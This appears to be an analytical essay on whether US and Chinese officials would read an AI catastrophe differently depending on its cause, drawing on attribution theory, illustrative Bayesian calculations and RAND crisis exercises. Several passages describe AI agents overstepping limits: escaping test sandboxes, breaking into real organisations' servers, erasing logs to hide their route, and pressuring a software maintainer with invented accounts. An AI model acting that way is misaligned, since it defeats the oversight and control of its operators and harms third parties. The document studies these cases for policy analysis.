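# Whether rival governments would read an AI disaster differently if its cause were misuse, accident or misalignment

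## Three kinds of AI disaster and the ways a rival can read them

US companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, operate computers and work for hours without supervision. These abilities can also do damage, and researchers speak of an AI catastrophe or AI disaster when a system causes very great harm or helps people to cause it. For a sense of scale, California's SB 53, a state law on the most powerful models, sets its threshold at death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*).

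The United States and China are strategic rivals competing to build the strongest models, so each would closely watch a disaster that began with the other's model. Some people hope that a first catastrophe would frighten the two governments into cooperation, which assumes that officials in the rival country would see the danger as theirs too. They might instead blame a competitor's carelessness or suspect an attack. Their interpretation could depend on whether a terrorist had used the model, the system had malfunctioned, or it had seemed to act on goals of its own.

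### Who meant the harm

Most schemes for classifying AI disasters sort them by who, if anyone, intended the harm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts events that kill nearly everyone by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts severe harms in much the same way, because a hostile user, a hostile system and an honest mistake call for different defences.

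Suppose the same event happens three times. False commands reach the control system of a power grid, a city of two million loses electricity in January, and eighty people die before the power returns.

- A *misuse disaster* is serious harm that people, such as terrorists or criminals, cause on purpose with an AI system. Here an extortion gang has a model find a flaw in the utility's control software and then shuts down the substations.
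- An *accident disaster* is serious harm from a deployed AI system that fails or errs, with nobody intending it and no sign of the system pursuing a goal against instructions. Here the utility uses an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers by itself) to install security updates. The agent works from an outdated map of the network and sends a shutdown command to substations that are still in service.
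- A *misalignment disaster* is serious harm from an AI system that appears to pursue a goal its developers and users did not want pursued that way. Here a contractor has an agent test the utility's defences on a copy of the network, with orders to stay off the real one. The agent gets past the barrier, shuts down the real substations to complete the test, and erases the log entries that recorded its route.

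The words "that way" are important to the last definition. The agent in the example has no goal beyond its assigned test, but it is misaligned because it used means that its instructions ruled out.

The word "appears" is needed because nobody can directly observe a machine's intention. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by whether the system "knowingly" caused the harm, and they count even an instinctive bias left by training as knowing. A foreign ministry official cannot apply that test, but may learn whether the system disobeyed an instruction, broke through a barrier or hid what it had done.

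Other papers classify AI harms differently. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to the people who run them, classifies all harm under a well-meaning operator as unintentional, however severe, which groups the accident with the misalignment blackout. Shah and colleagues also describe structural risks, which are harms that arise from the interplay of many parties with no single one at fault. These matter less here because they seldom produce one datable event for a foreign government to react to. A rival may well suspect a deliberate attack by a state, which falls outside the three kinds.

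### Three readings and the conduct that reveals them

In a *shared-danger reading*, a foreign government judges that the same thing could happen to it or through its own systems. In a *rival's-lapse reading*, it judges that the disaster shows the other country's carelessness or bad system rather than a danger of the technology. In a *hostile-act reading*, it judges that the rival caused the event deliberately, whatever the rival says.

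Geography limits which of these is plausible. If the blacked-out city and the model are both American, Chinese officials have little reason to suspect an American operation, though some might suspect that the US staged the disaster to justify new controls on Chinese technology. If the city is Chinese and the model American, an attack is one of the first explanations they would consider. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played rival states in simulated nuclear crises, and the game sometimes escalated a move beyond what the model had chosen, to simulate an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models took their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression and did not disclose their own, despite prompting. People may behave differently, but a government still can't believe that a disaster was an accident if the other side never offers that explanation.

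Outsiders cannot observe a reading directly, but each one should leave its own trail of conduct.

| Reading | Wording of statements | Rules at home | Offers to the other side | Propaganda and sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Names the technology as the problem, for all countries | Inspections of, or new limits on, the government's own developers | Technical help; requests for logs and findings | Little gloating in state media |
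| Rival's lapse | Names the company, its regulator or the political system | None for domestic developers; perhaps a ban on the foreign product | Condolences, perhaps relief supplies | Exporters pitch their own models as the safe choice |
| Hostile act | Speaks of an attack and rejects the official explanation | Military and network alerts; removal of the rival's technology | None; demands for an account | Accusations before allies and international bodies |

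These signs differ in strength. Wording is weak evidence because a government gives up almost nothing by choosing it. A rule that binds a government's own developers is better evidence that it sees a shared danger, because the rule costs money and slows development. The evidence is stronger if the rule comes soon after the event and addresses the particular failure, and weak if officials had already been drafting it for two years. Offers of help are ambiguous, since a technical team that comes to assist also learns a great deal about the rival's grid. A ban on the other country's models can pass for a safety measure while leaving every domestic system unchanged.

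### What officials say, believe and do

What a government says publicly, what its officials privately believe and what it does later are separate facts, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

What officials say about a disaster can differ from what they believe, in either direction. They may call AI a common danger without much believing it, because the phrase is easy to say and makes the competitor look reckless. They may also believe it and keep quiet, because saying so would mean admitting that their own laboratories are dangerous too. A government could mock its rival in state media and, in the same week, order a discreet inspection of its own power grid. Anyone who read only the newspapers would wrongly conclude that this government saw the disaster as the rival's lapse rather than a common danger.

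A speech by Xi Jinping in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 shows the difficulty. Xi called for AI systems to remain under human control. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, compares that call with Chinese policy. It finds the policy as competitive as the American one, with both governments much more concerned with who may have AI models than with what the models do. This judgement is about published policy and leaves open what Xi thinks.

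Even a government that sincerely sees a disaster as a shared danger will not necessarily halt. Officials who believe that their own systems could black out a city can tighten security and carry on, hurry to build better defences, propose talks, or wait for the other side to stop first. Both countries face the danger, but a government that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

Something close to this sequence has already happened between two competing companies. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, went through 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.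 It suspended its cyber tests at once. By the time it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August, it had also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, added new monitoring and resumed most of the work. It said that the world would benefit from a coordinated way of pacing AI development, and it went on building models. The parallel is loose, because governments are slower and more suspicious than companies that work under the same law. But here one competitor took another's incident as a warning about itself and partially paused its work for a few weeks.

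### Cases that belong to more than one kind

Real events will not fit the definitions neatly. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company.

Theft is the clearest example of a mixed case. Suppose the extortion gang steals its model from an American laboratory. The blackout is a misuse disaster because the gang intended it, but it also involves a security lapse by the laboratory, and officials in Beijing could choose to talk only about the lapse. Yet a stolen model can be used against a Chinese grid as easily as an American one, which gives Beijing a reason to see the danger as shared.

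The order in which news arrives may also affect how a rival reads a disaster. Gomez and colleagues note that under SB 53 the theft of a model's trained parameters counts as a critical safety incident only once death, injury or property damage follows. They propose that theft should trigger international escalation immediately, as should AI help in making weapons of mass destruction and a developer's loss of control over its system. A rival government that heard of the theft immediately would first see it as a lapse, perhaps weeks before anyone misused the model.

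The gang doesn't need to steal an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to run. Chatham House notes that China promotes such models, while the larger American firms generally do not release their models' parameters. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to cause a blackout, officials in Washington could say the lapse was the decision to publish it.

Record-keepers have the same trouble on a smaller scale. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) mentions an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI harms, about hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems. The database lists both the hackers and Meta as the system's deployers.

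Accident and misalignment are even harder to separate. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, and a thirteen-hour outage followed. They think the agent worked as designed. Whether that makes the outage an accident depends on whether anyone had told the agent to leave the live system alone.

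A vignette in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) deliberately makes the cause harder to classify. A man asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and while he is grocery shopping, it hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank. He never asked for a crime, the system came up with the hacking on its own, and the developer had skimped on security checks.

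Tests can also go wrong. In the incidents that Anthropic found, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A model that attacks real companies under those conditions might simply have been misinformed, which would make the event an accident. The Hugging Face breach is also a mixed case, because the models forced their way out of a test that OpenAI had failed to seal.

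One way to divide the blame is to correct the model's information and see whether it stops. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues did this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). During a July 2026 test there, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project, using internet access that the institute had allowed. It invented several accounts to press him into approving the code, and its written reasoning described the real people involved as simulated.

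The investigators went back to the moment before the attack and rewrote the summary the model was working from, adding up to sixteen pieces of evidence that the man was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. They used a simulator in place of the internet. Once they had added about four pieces, the model, when asked, called the attack harmful and out of bounds more than half the time. It still attacked in every sample, even with all sixteen. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

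So bad information cannot be the whole explanation, at least in simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues treat the security of the test as a separate failure that also needed fixing. A rival's officials could seize on either the bad information or the security failure.

### The label after the event

Attribution means working out who or what caused an event and convincing others of it. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) split attribution for AI systems into two parts: whether an AI agent caused the event, and why. They rated their confidence in both for the incidents that developers, governments and researchers had documented in 2026. Their confidence that an agent was responsible is high for thirteen of the sixteen entries in their table, but their confidence about the reason is high for only one, an academic experiment on pricing.

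Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents over about six weeks, although the facts stayed the same. On 30 July the company called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model, and added that no perfectly sharp line divides the two. On 31 August it described a failure of operational security plus two alignment problems. In September it classed the behaviour as misalignment and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model had said. Throughout, it maintained that the models had never pursued anything except the assigned exercise. Its explanation changed even though it had the full transcripts and could re-run the models at will.

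A victim has far less information. The examples in *Who Owns This Agent?* show that the owner of a damaged system sees the harm but usually has no evidence of which agent caused it or whose agent it was. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Bollinger and colleagues list four explanations that an outside investigator would have to tell apart: a misaligned system, a system that a human intruder has taken over, a system working normally in unusual conditions, and a performance staged for commercial reasons. They add that intelligence analysts have no established method for doing so. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that an attacker could use AI-made disinformation to hide its involvement.

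The choice of word also has financial and political consequences. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents draws investigators away from managers' decisions and so helps the company build its defence. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a commentary from the American right, uses the same diagnosis of human failure to argue against giving the government more power over AI.

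The incentives would be stronger between governments. The country where a disaster began has reason to call it misalignment, because doing so puts the blame on a technology that other countries are building too. Its rival can see that motive and may discount the label, even when it is correct.

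## Why the cause should matter: theories of blame and threat

A rival government that discounts the official explanation still has to decide for itself what caused the disaster. McArthur (1972), a psychologist, argued that people's beliefs about causes shape what they expect and what they do next. If officials are like other people in this respect, they should respond differently to a blackout they blame on a gang than to an identical one they blame on an AI model.

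Three theories help to explain how rival governments would interpret an AI disaster. They come from public policy, social psychology and the study of how governments misjudge each other. None of them deals with AI disasters, so applying them to one is an extrapolation.

### How people and governments settle on a cause

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in 1989 that people fight over a public problem largely by fighting over its *causal story*, the account of who or what caused it. She sorted these stories by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result.

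| | Someone wanted the harm | Nobody wanted the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acted on purpose | Intentional | Inadvertent |
| A thing or force without a will acted | Mechanical | Accidental |

Floods are accidental causes. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, classes companies that chose profit over controlling their pollution as an intentional cause. In *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of American newspaper coverage, the inadvertent causes include politicians who cut vaccination programmes without realising that the disease would spread. A mechanical cause is a thing that carries out somebody else's purpose, such as a machine running its owner's program.

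Each story implies a different remedy. If nobody is to blame, the government can only offer relief and prepare better. If someone was careless, the remedy is training or regulation, and if someone acted with malice, it is punishment.

In *The processes of causal attribution* (1973), the psychologist Harold Kelley held that ordinary people decide whether a cause lies in a person or in that person's circumstances by looking for whatever the effect varies with. They use three kinds of information. *Consensus* is whether other people behave the same way in the same situation. *Distinctiveness* is whether this person behaves this way only in this situation. *Consistency* is whether the behaviour recurs whenever the situation does. In an example from JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, if many students struggle with an exam, the exam is probably the cause, and if only one does, the cause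 probably lies with that student.

A foreign official could blame an AI disaster on the rival's company or regulator, or on the technology, which the official's own country is building too. Macmillan's *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World*, a psychology textbook, explains that a cause inside the actor reflects badly on the actor, while an outside cause excuses it, and that people strongly expect a repeat only when they think the cause is lasting. The official would therefore see a shared danger only if the cause seemed both to extend beyond the rival and to be lasting. A freak coincidence can be nobody's fault and still give a foreign government no reason to inspect its own systems.

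In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the international relations scholar Robert Jervis (1968) argued that decision-makers fit new information into what they already believe, especially when it is ambiguous. They tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised, disciplined and coordinated than those states are. When another government does something unwelcome, they attribute it to that government's nature and overlook the pressures on it. If the action harms them, they tend to think that harm was its purpose.

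One of his examples is a dispute between the United States and Germany over Samoa in the late 1880s, in which agents of both countries there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's conduct was official policy. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) gives a more serious example from the Korean War. American leaders believed that China had no reason to fear the troops advancing towards its border at the Yalu River, so when China intervened, they could explain it only by unremitting Chinese hostility.

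These patterns come from selected historical cases, and Jervis concedes that scholars study conflicts more often than peaceful dealings. He also accepts that the suspicion can be reasonable, since an official may judge that mistaking an enemy for a friend would do more harm than an unnecessary quarrel.

### Misuse: a common enemy or a badly guarded laboratory

In Stone's terms, the extortion gang's blackout would be an intentional story, and both governments would want the culprits in prison. The blackout is the easiest of the three disasters to treat as a common problem.

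If the gang stole the model, however, a rival could just as plausibly blame the laboratory's carelessness, and could find evidence for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts from government, industry and academia. They worried that many leading laboratories guard their models more like universities or start-ups than like holders of a sensitive national technology, and several described the theft of a model's parameters as a geopolitical risk.

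Kelley's question about consensus then matters. Officials in Beijing who think only American laboratories are so loosely run will see an American lapse. Officials who suspect Chinese laboratories are no better guarded have reason to worry about their own. Several of the experts also noted that groups unable to train a strong model could still turn a stolen one into a weapon, and that is true whichever country it is stolen from.

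Jervis's work gives reason to expect a less friendly response, in which Beijing suspects that the gang works for Washington. If two capitals could mistakenly believe that unruly agents in Samoa were carrying out government policy, Beijing could make the same mistake about American criminals. Only evidence that doesn't fit the suspicion would dispel it. Jervis gives the example of Hitler, who at first demanded only areas with ethnically German populations. Observers could still believe that he only wanted to unite the Germans, until he took over Czechoslovakia. By the same logic, Beijing could still suspect American sponsorship if the gang blacked out only Chinese cities, but would have much less reason to if it also blacked out an American one.

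Even a cooperative response would be narrow. Two governments that blame criminals can work together on arrests and on protecting model parameters without either having to ask whether its own models are safe when users mean no harm.

### Accident: one bad product or a fault of complex systems

A rival looking for someone to blame for the accident blackout will prefer the inadvertent story, in which managers let an unreliable tool shut down substations without human approval. The event could also pass for bad luck, because the agent worked from an outdated map of the network. The malfunction would then seem specific to one product, and a Chinese utility with a different agent and a current map would seem to have nothing to learn from it.

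In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) applies to AI agents the idea of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed for high-risk technologies. Perrow argued that in a system with many interacting parts and little slack, failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. AI agents act quickly and unpredictably, and companies are adding them to systems that were already complex. Jackson also lists incidents at various firms in which agents leaked sensitive information, hacked other agents or wiped a company's code. On this view the outdated map hardly matters, because China's grid would sooner or later have an accident of its own.

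Incidents at other firms might convince an engineer that the danger is general, but a minister looking at one failed product can easily dismiss them. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* reports that people give too much weight to an actor's character and use consensus information least. Incidents at other firms are consensus information, so they could be the best evidence of a general danger and still have little effect on what officials conclude.

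Jackson's argument also gives a competitor a reason to stay silent. He thinks that a country that manages AI accidents well could overtake one that reached advanced AI first but suffered more from its mistakes. A government that accepted this could recognize that it faced the same danger, repair its own grid and let its rival go on having accidents.

If an American AI agent accidentally causes a blackout in a Chinese city, officials who already think of Washington as disciplined and coordinated may see a run of small errors as a plan. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory in Psychology* describes a related habit called personalism. When someone's behaviour seems intended to affect us, we take it personally and overlook the situation both sides are in.

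### Misalignment: the widest danger and the hardest to believe

The misalignment blackout does not fit Stone's table, because an agent that breaks its orders to finish a test is neither a tool carrying out its owner's purpose nor a force of nature. Officials would probably put the case in the nearest familiar category, the developer's carelessness.

Kelley's theory suggests that a misalignment disaster should worry foreign governments most. Developers in both countries train their models in similar ways. If the fault comes from the training method rather than one company's mistake, other models should have it too, and it will persist until someone finds a better method. When Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI's breach, it was in effect checking for what Kelley called consensus, and it found three cases.

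A ministry faced with the first disaster of this kind would have little to compare it with and would have trouble recognising it. Jervis cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the colours of the suits reversed. People found these cards harder to recognise than normal ones and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first. Officials have seen plenty of sabotage and incompetence, but a machine that disobeys to finish its job is new to most of them. The breaches of 2026 have made the idea more familiar, although nobody died in them.

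The physical evidence makes recognition harder still. A human saboteur would also leave the signs that separate misalignment from malfunction, such as a broken barrier or erased logs. Jervis warns that people overlook how well their evidence may fit a different theory. Before the German invasion of Norway, the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards the Norwegian coast. They expected the ships to break out into the Atlantic and took the movement as confirmation, although the early part of the route was the same for an invasion.

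A warning sent in good faith may be taken as a threat. In 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Nixon that the situation in the Middle East was unacceptable. Jervis thinks the Soviet leaders may have believed they were meeting their obligation to consult the Americans about a threat to peace, but the Americans took his message as a threat. The same could happen to a government that warns its rival that an American or Chinese model may be loose in the rival's power grid.

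### How evidence could move a suspicious official

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much judgments about the cause depend on who supplies the evidence. Suppose the blacked-out city is Chinese and the model American. An official in Beijing at first sees a 30% chance that the cause was a covert American operation, a 50% chance that criminals used the model, and a 20% chance that the model acted alone.

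To apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, the official multiplies the starting probability of each cause by the probability of the new evidence if that cause were the true one. The official then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

The first piece of evidence is a statement from Washington that the model caused the blackout. Washington would very likely say this if the model did act alone (probability 0.9), and just as likely if the blackout was a covert operation, because it would want exactly this excuse. If criminals did it, Washington would normally name them, so the probability is only 0.2. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 0.3 for the operation, 0.5 for criminals and 0.2 for the model gives 0.27, 0.10 and 0.18, which add up to 0.55. Dividing each product by 0.55 puts the operation at 49% and the model at 33%.

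Outside investigators then publish their findings. Perhaps they re-ran the model from its logs and it broke out again without human help. The probability of such evidence would be 0.8 if the model acted alone, 0.1 if there was an operation and 0.05 if criminals did it.

| | Covert operation | Criminals | Model acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Probability of Washington's statement | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
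| Belief after the statement | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Probability of the investigators' evidence | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Belief after the evidence | 15% | 3% | 82% |

Washington's statement makes the official more suspicious of Washington because it makes criminals a much less likely cause. It doesn't help separate the other two causes, so an American operation is still one and a half times as likely as the model acting on its own, just as it was before the statement. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who compares theories of how states judge their adversaries' intentions, explains that an action reveals little if a hostile government could take it as easily as a well-meaning one. Handing over the logs and letting foreign engineers test the model would expose American secrets, and Washington's willingness to accept that would give Beijing much better evidence.

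The investigators' evidence counts against an operation because an operation would rarely produce it. Suppose the official thinks the investigators are close to Washington and could be helping with a cover-up, and so raises the probability that an operation would produce this evidence from 0.1 to 0.6. After reading the same report, the official would still think an attack more likely than not, with a 52% probability for an operation and 46% for the model as the cause.

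Starting beliefs matter as well. An official might initially put the probability that the operation was the cause at 60%, criminals at 30% and the model at 10%. Even with full trust in the investigators, that official would end up only 56% confident that the model was the cause. The official would be reasoning rationally, and would need a second independent investigation to become as confident as the first official.

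Real officials may not reason this way. *Attribution Theory* contrasts Kelley's picture of people as intuitive scientists with research on judgement that casts doubt on whether they are even good intuitive statisticians. Johnson (2022), in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, argues that when nobody can assign probabilities, people adopt a story that feels right and use it to imagine what will happen next. The first AI catastrophe could easily be such a case. The arithmetic is a guide to how much good evidence ought to change a suspicious person's beliefs, but people who have settled on a story may respond to that evidence much less.

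### What a shared-danger reading requires

Together, the theories imply that a foreign government will see a disaster as a shared danger when its officials believe the stated cause, think the same fault could exist in their own systems, and can admit this without doing themselves much harm. Jervis's work explains why officials are hard to convince, and Kelley's explains when people look for a fault beyond the actor involved. Stone's work explains why the admission can be harmful, since blaming the technology also means blaming everyone who is building it.

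Doubts about whether the American model acted alone compound doubts about whether Chinese models have the same fault. If the official who is 82% sure that the American model acted alone sees an even chance that Chinese models would do the same, that official should put the chance that this particular danger exists in China at about 41%. A well-documented case at a Chinese laboratory could raise that figure more than any number of further reports about American models.

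The three kinds of disaster meet these requirements to different degrees:

- Misuse is easy to believe, since everyone knows that criminals exist, and cheap to admit, since blaming terrorists embarrasses no one's engineers. Whether officials see the same fault at home depends on how well they think their own models are guarded.
- An accident is also easy to believe, and a government can admit the risk without casting doubt on its whole AI industry. The difficulty is that officials can tell themselves that their own products are different.
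- Misalignment is the most likely to be a fault in everyone's models. It is also the hardest to believe and the most expensive to admit, because a government that admits it throws doubt on every advanced model that its own companies have built.

If this is right, rivals would agree soonest after a terrorist attack, and their agreement would be about terrorists. After a misalignment disaster, agreement would take longer and might never come, but if the evidence convinced both sides, they would agree about the technology itself.

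Some circumstances can make admission easier. A government may be able to tell its rival in private what it would never say in public. It loses less face if several countries have already had similar incidents, and it falls less far behind in the race if the rival has accepted limits first. Even then the race may go on. In a formal model, Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that a limited disaster leaves both sides' incentive to deploy first intact.

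### Whether officials pick the story afterwards

A sceptic could accept all of this psychology and still deny that it matters, arguing that governments want to win the AI race, so they decide what serves that aim and then choose whichever cause justifies the decision. Public policy scholars lend this some support. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Establishing Causality* describes causal stories as a way to persuade policymakers to adopt a particular solution. Shanahan, Jones and colleagues (2018) write in *The Narrative Policy Framework* that politicians understand telling a story to be as important as the action taken. Jervis himself notes that a statesman may begin with no definite perception and develop one that fits what he has already done.

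This is probably right about much of what governments say in public. It is less convincing about what they do, because officials cannot work out what serves their interests without some view of the facts. Beijing wants its power grid to work, so it has a reason to inspect Chinese agents if it thinks they could fail as the American one did, but not if it thinks the fault was limited to one American product.

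Officials within a government also have different interests. Jervis describes a study in which executives from sales, accounting and production received the same data about a hypothetical company and had to recommend what was best for the company as a whole. Their answers heavily reflected their own departments. After an AI disaster, a security ministry might look for an enemy operation, a cyber agency for a technical flaw and a trade ministry for a chance to sell domestic models. Good evidence that the model acted alone would help the cyber agency persuade the others, even if all the officials were defending their own department's interests.

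Stone associated stories of intentional causes with conservatives and stories of inadvertent causes with liberals. According to *Measles, Media and Memory*, both kinds appeared in two newspapers with different politics, so political loyalty did not determine which kind a newspaper printed. The coverage moved towards intentional causes over the years while American vaccination policy moved in a liberal direction, so the stories did not determine policy either.

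A causal story that officials choose for convenience can also influence their later judgments. *Constructing Causal Stories* reports three experiments in which participants forgot or misremembered details irrelevant to their goals, and the causal story they had settled on shaped how they applied their knowledge to new situations. Laboratory tasks differ greatly from government work, but officials who blame one blackout on American negligence for propaganda may sincerely believe the same of the next.

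The sceptic's view and the theories lead to different predictions. If interests alone decided how a rival government responded, its private conduct should be much the same after blackouts of equal size, whether the cause was misuse, accident or misalignment. It would blame the other country in public each time, and at home it would order the same inspections or none. If the inspections differed with the cause, and officials ordered them without telling foreign audiences, propaganda would be a poor explanation for the difference.

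## What officials chose in simulated AI crises

Officials seldom publish what they decide in private, and they have not yet had to respond to an AI catastrophe. Researchers can partly make up for this with *tabletop exercises*, in which participants play decision-makers and talk through an invented crisis while facilitators give them news of it. The players argue among themselves, with no foreign audience to impress, so if their advice still changes with the cause of the disaster, that is evidence against the sceptical view that officials pick a cause to suit a policy they have already chosen.

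RAND runs these exercises on AI in a format called "The Day After", which had already been used to study nuclear proliferation, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. In October 2025, RAND researcher Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now claims hundreds of simulations. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. One of the nine scenarios bears on the cause of a disaster, because the players had to respond to the same deaths while suspecting several different culprits.

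### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario that RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

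In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The facilitators ask the players what the president should do.

Players in all four runs argued about the culprit, and what they wanted from China depended on the answer.

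| Suspected culprit | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Necessary partner |

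The players thought these responses were mutually exclusive. Smith and colleagues explain that the United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for close help against an AI agent. Doing a little of each until they knew more, as uncertain governments often do, would fail because a Chinese leader who saw American forces mobilising would have good reason to refuse the help. The players had to settle the cause before they could choose a policy, so attribution became the main demand in every run.

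Suppose, using invented numbers, that confronting China when it is innocent does one unit of harm, and that cooperating with China when it is guilty does three, because it gives Beijing time to move on Taiwan. If *p* is the probability that China is guilty, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from confrontation and 3*p* from cooperation. Confrontation does less expected harm whenever *p* is above 25%. A careful official could therefore favour mobilising against China while believing that it was probably innocent.

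In the earlier calculation, an official in Beijing who trusted the outside investigators put the probability of an American operation at 15%, while one who suspected them of a cover-up put it at 52%. If the threshold for confronting Washington were 25%, the first official would cooperate and the second would confront, although both had read the same report. For both to cooperate, the evidence has to make an attack by the rival quite unlikely, not just make a rogue AI the likeliest explanation.

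RAND's players did no such calculations, but they wanted a quick way to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and a way to tell whether an agent's attack was accidental or intended. Many observed that the people able to do this work are mostly in private companies, so the government might have to ask AI laboratories for help. Firms whose own models might be at fault would then carry out part of the investigation, and a foreign government could reasonably doubt the result.

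The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, which they called no-regret options. They wanted to harden the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. To observers abroad, these steps would be hard to distinguish from the military and network alerts of a government that believes its rival has attacked. Beijing could conclude that Washington blamed China, even if Washington was still unsure, and respond with alerts of its own.

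### What the players wanted once the culprit was an AI

In the second turn, set a week later, the facilitators tell the players as settled fact that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their motives. The scenario is an extreme misalignment disaster.

Players in all four runs now said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing on the danger of rogue AI, set up before any crisis so that both governments would already be familiar with the problem. They also wanted ready-made plans for rapid diplomacy, since nobody could negotiate arrangements from nothing in a week. Players in one run added that the two governments would need a line the agent could not reach, because an agent this widespread would probably have compromised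 the world's telecommunications.

After the facilitators announced that a misaligned AI had caused the disaster, the participants accepted the explanation and wanted China's help. This is the clearest evidence from any of the exercises that a misalignment disaster could turn American officials towards cooperation with a rival. It fits the theories of blame quite well, because the announcement removed the difficulty of believing that a misaligned AI was responsible.

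The exercise gives weaker evidence that the players thought Chinese and American models had the same fault. They had a simpler reason to call Beijing, because the agents were already everywhere and no country could clear them from its networks alone. By contrast, the misalignment blackout is confined to one city, so Washington would need nothing from Beijing to restore the power, and Beijing could watch from a distance. The exercise therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that American officials would probably work with China against an agent loose in both countries. It does not show that either government would inspect its own laboratories after a disaster in the other's territory.

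The players' other requests support the same conclusion. They asked for options to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos, so they expected to need help from a government that they also expected to exploit them. In every run, at least some players wanted plans to develop and deploy AI quickly for cyber defence. They discussed counterattacks on the agent that ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They also wanted shutdown switches in robots and other connected machines. The capabilities and plans that Smith and colleagues list include no limits on how American companies train or release models, even though an AI had killed Americans in the United States. Such limits would have been the best outward sign that the players saw the disaster as a shared danger.

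*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers a rough comparison, since its scenario involves no disaster. China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have built it already and asks Washington for support. Girven's short list of what recurred over six runs consists of technical verification, dealings with AI laboratories, rapid analysis of threats and the ability to act fast. It includes nothing like the back channel. The list is too brief to prove much, but it suggests that RAND's participants did not routinely propose working with Beijing.

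### Who the players were

According to RAND's table of participants, fifty people took part. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven at principal level and ten at staff level. They came from the departments of defence, state, the treasury and commerce and from the intelligence agencies, and the former officials included deputy secretaries from more than one administration. The other thirty-three participants were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

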